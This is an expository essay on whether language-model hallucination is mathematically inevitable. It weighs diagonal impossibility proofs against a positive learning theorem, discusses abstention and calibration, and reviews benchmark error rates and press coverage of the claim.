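If the system is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly judged to stop. Anyone who trusts the system therefore knows that G always stops, but an accurate system can never reach that verdict itself. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that verdict, and G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. Because G checks a finished record instead of running the system, the proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever.

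This resembles Lucas's argument that minds are not machines, but Panigrahy and Sharan claim less. They claim only that people can outdo an AI system they trust, provided it is accurate. The human "proof" that G stops assumes that the system is accurate, and if it isn't, G may run forever. The system itself could prove that if it is accurate, G stops, but it can't assume its own accuracy and so certify G. A second AI system that trusted the first could certify G, so the theorem doesn't separate people from machines.

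The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single problem. A system that proved every famous conjecture in mathematics but abstained on G would fall short of human level. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the result is a worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They argue that a limit that applies to every accurate and trusted system is worth knowing about. Developers could add G to the system as a special case, but the extended system would have a new G.

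They also consider systems that are allowed to err at a controlled rate. If such a system outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Even then, for any such system that always stops, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it. So at least in this setting, a system that is allowed some error must still abstain on some programs.

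### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

People can usually answer a question however someone words it, which *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) calls consistent reasoning. The paper argues that an AI that attempts consistent reasoning must either make errors or be able to say "I don't know".

One of their problems concerns a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is to use only the faster one, for two seconds. The problem is difficult because a question may describe a rate with a program instead of writing "1/2". The program prints the digits 0.5000 and so on forever, and infinitely many different programs print the same number.

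Two results seem to conflict. If each problem has only one permitted wording, there is an AI that answers every problem correctly. But any AI that must answer every wording will err infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory.

Ties help show how both can be true. If the two rates are equal, any division between the treatments is correct, but an AI that compares digits will never find a difference and can't tell when to stop. If only one wording of the tie is permitted, the AI can memorize it and, for every other question, read digits until they differ. If every wording is allowed, the AI has to answer after reading finitely many digits. Someone can then write two programs that both print 0.5000 and so on while they run a copy of the AI on the question. If the copy chooses the second treatment alone, the first program makes a later digit larger, so that the first treatment is faster.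 If the copy chooses anything else, the second program does this instead, so the AI's answer is wrong either way.

Bastounis and colleagues note that one can write such a question for any given AI, and that it needs to be only about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's program. For a large language model, that again means a prompt containing the whole model.

Abstention solves the problem. In the proposed design, an AI receives a question and a time limit in minutes. Within that limit, it either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or outputs "I don't know". If the two rates differ, it will find the answer given enough time, but if they are tied, it will always output "I don't know". This resembles the proof search with a time limit, except that more time eventually settles every case except a tie. Nobody can tell in advance how many minutes a question will need.

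The result is sound for numbers that programs describe, but Bastounis and colleagues conclude from it, more broadly, that human-like intelligence "necessarily comes with human-like fallibility". One of their examples of rewording is a question about whether Lisa or John is taller, with the names and heights in a different order. The theorem doesn't show that this kind of rewording is difficult for an AI. The wordings that cause the errors contain programs built to defeat one particular AI, and a person whose behaviour someone could simulate would have the same trouble with such wordings.

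They also claim that an AI can't be "almost sure" of its answers, and must be either fully certain or no better than a coin toss. The theorem behind this claim rules out a randomized checker that detects errors with a probability above one half on every input. It allows a checker that is right 95% of the time on the questions people actually ask.

### Whether anyone would use a model that abstains

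Abstention helps only if developers build models that abstain and people are willing to use them. Imamura cites 2024 experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A company whose chatbot often answered "I don't know" might lose customers to one whose chatbot guessed.

Penalties for wrong answers can also reward a useless model. With one point off for each wrong answer, the SimpleQA results quoted earlier would give o4-mini a score of −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4. A model that always outputs "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both. (The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that knew about the penalty might abstain more.)

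The objection is serious for anyone predicting what companies will sell, but it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in the sense used in the proofs. If a company trains its chatbot to guess because users like that, the false answers result from that decision, and another company could decide differently.

No single balance between answers and errors suits everybody, and the stated confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues partly address this problem. Somebody who wants ideas for a quiz can set t = 0 and get the model's best guess every time, while somebody checking a drug dose can set t = 0.9. One model may be the best at every setting if the threshold is explicit, but otherwise each developer has to choose one balance for all users.

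Abstaining at the right time doesn't always require a powerful model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori. A model with some ability has a harder task because it must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. They also argue that estimating confidence correctly takes much less computation than answering correctly.

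A model can also give a less specific answer. The preprint contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A model may be uncertain about the day but not the season, just as the learner with two remaining candidates could answer question 3 but not question 4. It can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask the user what they meant. How useful these options are depends on the question. "Sometime in autumn" is enough for someone choosing a month for a party, but not for someone filling in a passport form.

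## How often the inevitable errors have to occur

A model that answers when it could have abstained will sometimes be wrong. The diagonal proofs guarantee infinitely many errors, but they don't establish how often those errors occur, because an infinite set of questions can have almost any total probability.

In an earlier example, question n had probability 1/2ⁿ, so a model that was wrong on every question after the first 20 erred only about once in a million queries. Suzuki and colleagues also use an example of this type.

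The error rate depends on which questions the model gets wrong and how fast the probabilities fall. With the same probabilities, a model that is wrong on every odd-numbered question errs two-thirds of the time. If question n instead has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), starting from 1, the questions from m onwards have a total probability of 1/m. A model that gets only the first 999,999 questions right then has an error rate of one in a million. A model can make infinitely many errors at any of these rates.

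### A positive theorem about probability

Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability of a model h as

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)),

where S is a question drawn at random from the query distribution and F₀(S) is its set of acceptable answers. Statisticians call this the 0-1 risk, because each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Unlike the error rates in the generation games, it doesn't depend on the order in which an adversary presents examples.

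Their main theorem is that some training procedure can make this probability as small as anyone likes, given enough good data. It holds for every query distribution and for every truth that has at least one acceptable answer to each question, even if no program can compute that truth. The data have to meet two conditions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
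- Every training answer is acceptable.

Suzuki and colleagues admit that the second condition is strong, but say the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. If 60% of the examples give Paris as the capital of France and 40% give Lyon, a program that has seen the question often enough can answer Paris.

The guarantee has two tolerances, one for the error rate and one for the risk of an unlucky training set. With both set to 0.01, at least 99% of training sets produce a model that errs on less than 1% of questions.

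The theorem has a uniform and a non-uniform version. In the uniform version, the developer knows in advance how many examples are enough for every query distribution in some class. In the non-uniform version, how many are enough depends on the distribution, which the developer doesn't know. *Understanding Machine Learning III*, a LessWrong post on a machine learning textbook, introduces non-uniform learning as a weaker form of learnability that applies more widely than the usual one.

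A program that simply memorizes its training data needs about 1.4 million examples to reach an average error rate of one in a million if each question is half as probable as the one before. It needs about 785 billion if question n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The non-uniform guarantee covers both cases, but a developer can't tell from it which one applies.

Suzuki and colleagues prove the non-uniform version for all query distributions. For the uniform version, the developer also has to know something about how long queries are, for instance that at least 99.6% of them have ten letters or fewer, but doesn't need to know anything about grammar or meaning.

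Without the information about length, no training procedure can give a uniform guarantee. If a developer has a million examples drawn from two million equally likely questions, some examples will be repeats, so the learner sees only about 39% of the questions on average. The answers to the rest could be anything, and for some set of correct answers the learner gets at least half of all questions wrong on average. Srebro's *PAC Learning and VC Theory II* gives the version for questions with two possible answers. The minimum error rate is then a quarter, because a guess about an unseen question is right half the time.

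### The program that only memorizes

The proof of the positive theorem uses a program that Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer. It returns the stored answer to any of these questions and an empty string to any other question.

An empty string usually counts as an error under their definition, but it states nothing false. With clean data, every stored answer is acceptable, so the program never hallucinates in the ordinary sense of the word, even after a single example. Its hallucination probability under that definition is at most the share of questions it leaves unanswered. The theorem can therefore also be read as showing that a program that never states a falsehood can come to answer nearly every question people ask.

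The proof finds out how many examples this takes:

1. Choose a length n such that questions longer than n have a total probability of at most some small number τ. Give up on those questions.
2. If the alphabet has a letters, there are fewer than a^(n+1) questions of length n or less. Sort them by probability and give up on the rarest too, as long as their total stays below τ.
3. Each remaining question has a probability of at least τ/a^(n+1). After m examples, the chance that a particular one has never appeared is at most exp(−mτ/a^(n+1)).
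4. Multiply this by a^(n+1) to get an upper limit on the chance that any of them is missing. Choose m large enough to push the result below 2τ.

The program then errs on less than a share 2τ of questions, except with a probability below 2τ. Solving for m gives their Proposition 26:

m = (a^(n+1)/τ) × ln(a^(n+1)/(2τ)),

where τ has to be less than half of the smaller tolerance. (The paper prints the number of all possible strings, which is infinite, in place of a. The proof uses the number of letters.)

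Take an alphabet of two letters, a cut-off of 10, τ = 0.004 and both tolerances at 0.01. Then a^(n+1) is 2^11 = 2,048, and dividing by 0.004 gives 512,000. The logarithm of 2,048/0.008 = 256,000 is about 12.45, so m is about 6.4 million. Longer questions and larger alphabets increase this quickly:

| Letters in the alphabet | Cut-off length | Possible questions up to that length | Examples needed by the formula |
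|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | 6.4 million |
| 2 | 20 | 2,097,151 | 10.2 billion |
| 57 | 17 | 7 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10³⁵ |

The last row uses capital and small letters, four punctuation marks and the space. Its cut-off is just long enough for "What is language?".

The guarantee takes 6.4 million examples for 2,047 questions because it has to cover a distribution in which some question that the program can't give up on comes up only once in 512,000 times. The formula also gives a larger number than is needed to make the average error rate low. A question with probability p adds p(1 − p)^m to that average, which is never more than 1/(2.718m), so about 126,000 examples already bring the average down to 1%. The larger number guards against unlucky training sets.

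A developer can also check progress without knowing the distribution. The chance that a new question is missing from the training data is called the missing mass, and it equals the share of new questions the memorizer leaves unanswered. Kalai and colleagues describe a way to estimate it, originally from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of training examples that occur exactly once by the total number of examples. If 200,000 of a million training questions occur only once, the memorizer will have no answer to about 20% of new questions. This partly makes up for the weakness of the non-uniform guarantee, because the developer can find out afterwards whether there was enough data.

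### A refutation, but not a recipe

Suzuki and colleagues offer this program to rebut one reading of the diagonal proofs, not as a chatbot anyone would want to use. They argue, in the words of their title, that the "innate" inevitability of hallucinations "cannot explain practical LLM issues". The reading they reject is that some truth makes every model fail in a way that matters in practice, whatever its data and algorithm. To refute this, they need one procedure that succeeds for every possible truth.

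That is why they avoid assumptions that would make the task easier. If they assumed that a program can compute the truth, a defender of the diagonal proofs could reply that this excludes the very truths that cause the errors. Without that assumption, the positive theorem applies even to the uncomputable truth in their Theorem 8, on which every model errs infinitely often. A large enough lookup table limits those errors to questions that hardly anyone asks.

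The refutation works because the diagonal theorems allow a model's error rate to be arbitrarily low, so they don't imply any minimum above zero.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid needing exponentially many examples if the developer knows only how long questions tend to be. Suppose again that at least 99.6% of questions have ten letters or fewer. The 2,047 short questions and eight longer ones could all be equally likely, and a learner with about 1,000 examples would then err at least half the time for some set of correct answers. (The theorem as printed allows twice as many examples, but the no-free-lunch theorem behind it requires at least two questions per example.) This number is far smaller than 6.4 million, partly because it is for an error rate of 50% rather than 1%, but both numbers grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 57 letters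 and questions of up to 17 characters, the smaller number is about 4 × 10²⁹.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that real models don't necessarily need so much data, and that future work has to make stronger assumptions that reflect how natural language behaves. A learner that assumes sums follow a rule can work out the rule from a few thousand examples, while one that memorizes needs an example of every sum. It is hard to find assumptions that are both true of natural language and simple enough for a proof.

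They also conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble, the data or the algorithm is at fault. But in some cases nobody could ever collect enough data, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think that hallucination is unavoidable in practice.

Mohsin and colleagues partly take this route, because they list the amount of data that learning requires alongside the diagonal argument. Suzuki and colleagues' positive theorem undercuts the diagonal argument as an explanation of error rates, but not the argument about data, which their lower bound supports. That lower bound is also a worst-case result, though, and it applies to real questions only to the extent that their answers lack patterns a learner could use.

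### The analogy with Shannon's coding theorem

Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics can't settle whether infinitely many improbable errors are acceptable. They argue that engineers already accept such errors, and point to Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of information theory.

The theorem is about how far data from a random source can be compressed. For example, a coin might land heads 10% of the time. There are 2^1000 possible records of 1,000 tosses, so giving each its own fixed-length code would take 1,000 bits. But 600-bit codes are enough for every record with at most 146 heads, and the coin produces more heads than that in fewer than one record in 10,000. The system almost never fails in use, even though it fails on almost all possible records, having codes for at most one in 2^400 of them.

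The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a large number of possible failures must make a system useless, but it fits the memorizer better than a chatbot. A compression program can detect when a record has no code and send it uncompressed, with a marker. The memorizer can likewise detect a question it hasn't seen. A chatbot that guesses may give no sign that a question is unfamiliar, so its user can't tell when to switch to a slower and safer method. Coin flips are also random, whereas people may choose questions specifically to make a chatbot fail.

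### When a small probability is not negligible

The probability of hallucination depends on both the model and the distribution of queries it receives. In the open world that Bowen Xu describes, users' questions may not match the training data. For example, an AI designed to explore an unfamiliar planet may encounter conditions unlike those on Earth.

If no question is more than 100 times as common in use as in training, the error rate can rise at most a hundredfold, say from 0.01% to 1%. If users ask questions that could never have appeared in training, such as questions about next week's news, the theorem puts no limit on the error rate. This seriously restricts the positive theorem, but it doesn't support the diagonal argument, because these errors come from missing information and would occur even if the truth were easy to compute.

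Some users look for errors, so the questions a model receives aren't always a random sample. If a model errs on one question in a million, an attacker can find an error by trying about a million random questions, which takes less than three hours at 100 questions per second. The attacker can then keep asking the question that failed, or publish it, and the error rate on these queries is 100%.

A low average error rate therefore offers little protection against people who choose their questions, and they may not have to search long for one that produces an error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of a made-up prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no factual completion. When people choose their questions, it matters whether errors exist at all, as in the worst-case theorems. But those theorems guarantee errors only under specially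 constructed truths, so an attacker can't learn from them where to look in the actual world.

**A rare error can be very costly.** The hallucination probability gives a wrong film date the same weight as a wrong drug dose. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong, at an average cost of £1 per error. It also gets every question about one unusual drug wrong, at a cost of £1 million each, but only one question in 100,000 is about that drug. The drug errors add 0.001 percentage points to the hallucination probability, but they add £10 to the average cost per question, compared with £0.01 for all the other errors.

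The theorem can be adapted if the cost of an error has an upper limit. For example, if an error can cost up to £1 million, a developer can keep the average cost below £1 per question by requiring an error rate below one in a million. The memorizer then needs far more data, because the tolerance τ is in the denominator of the formula. If the cost has no upper limit, even a tiny error rate may be too high.

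**Even a low error rate produces many errors when a service answers enough questions.** With an error rate of one in a million and a billion queries a day, a service gives 1,000 wrong answers a day, or 365,000 a year. A user who asks 20 questions a day would get a wrong answer about once every 137 years, on average. An error rate that is negligible for each user can therefore still give the company, its regulator and its lawyers new cases every day. To average one error a year, the service would need an error rate of about one in 365 billion.

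The positive theorem still holds, since it guarantees only that any error rate above zero can be achieved. But "negligible" has to be defined as a number for each use. For a service with a billion queries a day, an error rate of one in a million means a thousand errors a day, which may be too many.

### A lower bound that does concern rates

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model's error rate must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration. The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the training data don't reveal which unseen statements are true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

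Suzuki and colleagues set this result aside because they misread it as being about training data that differ from the real-world distribution. Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the same distribution they use to judge the model, and assume that these documents contain no errors.

The two theorems are compatible, and both depend on the missing mass. If a fifth of the facts in the data occur only once, a memorizer will have no answer to roughly a fifth of new questions about facts of that kind, and a calibrated model that generates statements freely will produce false ones at about the same rate. More data can reduce both rates, but only as fast as new facts become rarer.

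Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement that isn't in its training data. If there are at most 1,000 true statements, and a million statements missing from the training data are all equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 99%, at least 90% of the model's new statements are false, whether or not it is calibrated. Larger training sets don't by themselves remove this minimum as long as the model keeps innovating.

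Under these assumptions, the only sure way to avoid hallucination is never to say anything new, as the memorizer does. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate last Tuesday, but wrong for arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

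## Experiments and measured error rates

An experiment could test Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, and a calibrated base model gets just 5% of birthdays wrong, at least one of the proof's assumptions probably fails for that model. Published error rates for chatbots can't replace this test, because chatbots have had further training, after which the minimum may no longer apply.

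No experiment can confirm or refute the diagonal theorems. If a model answers a million questions correctly, Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues still holds, because the errors may occur on other questions or under a different ground truth. One wrong answer doesn't confirm a claim about all models. It doesn't even show that this model hallucinates in their sense, because their definition requires an error at every stage of training and a test examines only one. Xu and colleagues turned to proof partly because nobody can test every possible input.

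An experiment can show that a model's error rate is probably below some limit. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% has only about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 random questions without a mistake. A perfect score on 3,000 questions is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but no test, however long, can show that it is zero. Experiments can also help find the cause of errors. If a theorem is supposed to explain why models fail at a task, researchers can check whether the models also fail at similar tasks that the theorem doesn't cover.

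### The tests of 2023 and 2024

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested two of Meta's Llama models and three of OpenAI's GPT models to "empirically validate" their claims about tasks models can't do.

One task was to list every string of a given length over a small alphabet. For length 2 and the letters a and b, the answer is aa, ab, ba, bb. The time-bound argument applies here because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter. Each model had three tries at each length and passed if any of its lists contained all the right strings and no others, ignoring repeats. The prompt required direct answers, without scripts or approximations.

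| Model | Greatest length passed with a, b | Greatest length passed with a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 (4 strings) | 1 (3 strings) |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 (8 strings) | 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 (32 strings) | 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-4 | 6 (64 strings) | 4 (81 strings) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 (64 strings) | 5 (243 strings) |

All five models failed to list all 128 strings of length 7 over two letters, an answer of 896 letters. That is far too short for the time-bound argument to explain the failures. Every model had room for at least 4,096 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo correctly listed the 243 strings of length 5 over three letters, which is a longer answer. It failed the same task when the letters were changed to x, y and z. Changing the letters doesn't change how many steps the task needs, so a limit on computation can't explain the difference.

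Occasional slips are a more likely cause. Suppose a model has an independent 3% chance of leaving out or garbling each string. With three tries, it has a 76% chance of passing at length 5, 37% at length 6 and 6% at length 7. Models also read text as tokens that often span several letters, which may make single letters harder to track. The ban on scripts also ruled out the obvious method, which is to print all 128 strings with a few lines of code.

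Newer models could pass at length 7 or even 17 without refuting anything. At length 40 there are more than a trillion strings, and no chatbot will write them all out.

The other main task used an unfamiliar ordering of strings. The strings were binary numbers written with b for 0 and a for 1, and a dollar sign meant "less than". The models saw examples such as "a comes before ab" and "ab comes before aa", covering the numbers up to 8 or up to 16. They then had to judge new statements as true, false or unknown.

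Each version had ten statements, made from five pairs of strings in both orders, and a model passed if it got all ten right in at least one of three runs. In one version, both strings in a statement appeared in the examples, but not together. The answer, such as that a must come before aa, could be worked out by combining examples. In the other version, at least one string was new, and a model could also pass by answering "unknown" to everything.

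All five models failed both versions, with the shorter and the longer set of examples. They couldn't combine the examples reliably, and they also contradicted themselves, for instance by answering "unknown" for one order of a pair and "true" for the other.

Xu and colleagues present this test as a companion to Theorem 4, which is about orderings that a model can't learn. But the theorem builds a special ordering for each model from that model's mistakes, while the test used the ordinary order of the binary numbers. A program that outputs "unknown" every time would have passed the second version of the test, so no theorem about all computable models can explain why these five models failed it.

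The results record only passes and failures, so they also don't show how close a model came to passing. A model with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get all ten right in only 11% of runs, and would fail the test about 71% of the time.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues also tested whether models could return a particular letter of a string, such as the fifth. They say that some language models can learn this task, so their theorems don't predict failure. The test therefore works as a control, although they don't call it one. Each model saw five examples with 16-letter strings and was then tested on five new strings. All the models did well when asked for the first letter, but none could return the fifth letter of a string of 256 letters or more.

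Xu and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models fell short of what they could do in theory. Either would also explain the failures on lists and orderings. Together, the three tests are decent evidence that models of that period were bad at handling letters and chains of comparisons, but very weak evidence that limits on computability caused the failures.

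### Easy questions asked more than once

Models still get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original question and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

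On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. But when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variations, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest measure ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

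Part of the gap between the single-try and consistent scores is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The single-try score is relevant to someone who uses a chatbot once and checks the answer, but the consistent score is probably more relevant to a company that lets a model read thousands of meters without supervision.

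The impossibility proofs don't cover errors of this kind. The leading models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so the answers were within what they could compute. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text or symbols. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the best models, which scored 97%, may get well under 3% of all easy questions wrong.

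Rewording a question can also change whether a model gets it right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) covers 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in the original wording, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. The first figure ranged from 8% to 82% across models. Most of the models weren't among the strongest, judging by their median score of 2.9% on SimpleQA, so the best current models may be less sensitive to wording.

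These were arithmetic problems in different words. They didn't contain the specially written programs that Bastounis and colleagues used in their rewordings, so the Consistent Reasoning Paradox doesn't explain the errors. The errors do show that an error rate measured with a single wording is less stable than it looks.

### How often models state falsehoods when they could abstain

A test of how often models assert something false has to count wrong answers separately from abstentions. The SimpleQA figures OpenAI published in 2025 are an early example. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had almost the same accuracy, but of the questions they didn't get right, o4-mini answered 99% incorrectly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33%, abstaining on the rest.

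That last measure has become a common way to report hallucination. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses it in a test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test's current version has 3,000 private questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools.

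The hallucination rate on this test is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted),

so fully correct answers don't enter into it. This makes the rate easy to misread. A model that gets 65 questions out of 100 right and has a hallucination rate of 60% has given 21 wrong answers, not 60. And a model that gets 99 right and guesses wrongly on the last one has a hallucination rate of 100%.

The newest figures, from 17 November 2026, are in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but when it didn't know an answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than not.

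Other models abstain far more readily. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

The page also gives a net score, which appears to be the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. With that reading of the score, one can work out roughly how each model's responses divided up:

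| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

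The diagonal theorems can't explain why one model has a hallucination rate of 4% and another 59%, or the gap on SimpleQA. But the figures are relevant to OpenAI's reply that models can abstain, because they show that a model can decline many questions it would get wrong and still answer more than half of a difficult test correctly. They don't show that it can avoid errors entirely, since even 5% of 3,000 questions is 150 wrong answers.

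When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) described the 51% hallucination rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as one of the lowest. A year later the lowest rate was 4%. The questions changed in between, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the new questions are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

In its October 2026 update, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed "saturated" questions, which models had largely mastered, and added new ones. Models will keep making errors on a test that drops questions once they can answer them, however good they get. Replacing questions this way is sensible for telling models apart, but it makes the share of wrong answers a poor guide to how often chatbots err in everyday use, where many questions are probably much easier.

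### What web search changes

These tests also measure what a model knows without looking anything up, but many chatbots can search the web. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy, and a run of ten models in July 2026 included a comparison with live web search. Search improved every model, to between 84% and 95% accuracy. It helped even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was out of date or came from another country.

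The same run gave some idea of what goes wrong without search. The ten models produced 571 wrong answers, and the researchers could trace the origin of 153 of them:

| Type of wrong answer | Share of the 153 |
|---|---|
| An Australian rule that no longer applies | 66% |
| A rule from another country | 22% |
| A value that appears in no rule at all | 12% |

By this count, only about 18 answers were made up. Bowen Xu would class the largest group as outdated knowledge, which he doesn't regard as hallucination. That distinction might not matter to a patient who received the wrong treatment. The other 418 wrong answers may have a different mix of errors, and made-up values could be more common among them, because it is hard to confirm that a given value doesn't appear in any rule.

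This result fits the theory better than the listing test does, because search is the kind of outside help that Xu and colleagues exempt from Theorem 3. But the improvement from search doesn't confirm the theorem, since being able to look up answers would help whether or not the theorem is true. The remaining wrong answers (5% to 16%) don't confirm it either, because the correct answers were all in written policies and a lookup table could have held them.

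### Whether models know when to abstain

Low error rates without search depend on a model's ability to judge when it is likely to be wrong. *SimpleQA* and similar tests measure this ability only indirectly, by whether the model chooses to answer. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked for explicit probabilities on much harder questions. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers later cut the list to 87, partly because some conjectures already had answers.

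Models have become good enough at mathematics that people now run studies like this one. They have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They can do this even though provability is undecidable in general, because each proof has to settle only one conjecture.

The model's probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures, but "badly wrong as literal success probabilities". If the same is true of ordinary questions, telling a model to answer only when it is 90% sure won't produce answers that are right 90% of the time. A developer could partly correct for this by testing the model on questions with known answers. If the answers it rates as 97% likely to be right are right 90% of the time, the cut-off should be 97%.

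That correction works only if new questions resemble the tested ones. The study also covers only one model, and some of the conjectures needed similar proofs. In addition, the model left out every conjecture it rated below 50%. A careful model would most often have to abstain on those conjectures, so how well the model can recognize them remains unknown.

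## How the press, regulators and courts use the claim

News stories called hallucination unfixable before anyone had published the diagonal proofs. In August 2023, five months before Xu and colleagues' paper, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that people in the industry had begun to wonder whether the problem would ever be solved. The headline ended "This isn't fixable". In January 2025 *Nature* ran a news feature by Jones (2025), *AI hallucinations can't be stopped*. The rest of the title is about techniques that "can limit their damage".

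"Can't be stopped" may mean that engineers don't yet know how to stop hallucinations, or that stopping them is mathematically impossible. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for a better model.

### What the headlines changed

The OpenAI paper of September 2025 made the claim look like a confession. Swain (2025), in *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*, an article for Computerworld, called it "a significant admission". The article differs from the paper on several points:

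| Kalai and colleagues | Swain |
|---|---|
| Well-trained base models should make certain types of errors, but a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none | Language models "will always produce plausible but false outputs" |
| Hallucinations survive later training because most tests reward guessing, and new scoring rules could change that | The constraints "cannot be solved through better engineering" |
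| The error rate is at least twice a certain misclassification rate, minus two correction terms | The error rate is "at least twice" the misclassification rate |

(Swain does also report that the usual tests encourage guessing.)

The missing correction terms matter more than they might seem to. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which they assume is error-free, and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their result is

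error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training distribution.

If a model outputs only "I don't know", and that sentence makes up 10% of the training text, the sorting rule accepts that sentence and rejects all others. It therefore wrongly rejects 90% of the valid half, or 45% of all statements. Without the corrections, the formula says the model must err at least twice that often, or 90% of the time, although it never states anything false. With them, δ is 100% − 10% = 90%, which cancels the 90%, so the formula no longer implies any errors. In fairness to Swain, the short version also appears in the introduction to Kalai and colleagues' paper, with a sign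 that means "roughly at least".

In the Computerworld article, Swain writes that OpenAI acknowledged in the paper that hallucinations "remain a fundamental challenge for all large language models". Those words are from the announcement that Kalai and colleagues wrote for OpenAI's website. In the rest of the sentence, OpenAI says it is working to reduce hallucinations further. The same announcement lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception.

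Other outlets put the strong claim at the top and the exception further down. heise's *OpenAI Paper* calls hallucinations "apparently unavoidable" in its headline and acknowledges in its last lines that a model can give no answer instead of a false one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* also reports the proposal that models should stop responding when unsure. Both articles give roughly the right idea when read to the end, but their headlines contradict OpenAI's stated position.

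OpenAI's own wording made the mistake easy. Its announcement says that accuracy "will never reach 100%" because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine. This does not imply that models will always hallucinate, since a model can fall short of 100% accuracy by abstaining.

The Decoder also explains the cause differently, saying that models hallucinate because they learn to predict the next word and not to tell the truth. Kalai and colleagues reject this explanation. Their analysis covers any model that fits the distribution of its training text, however the model generates text, and they point out that people also speak one word at a time.

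### Third-hand versions

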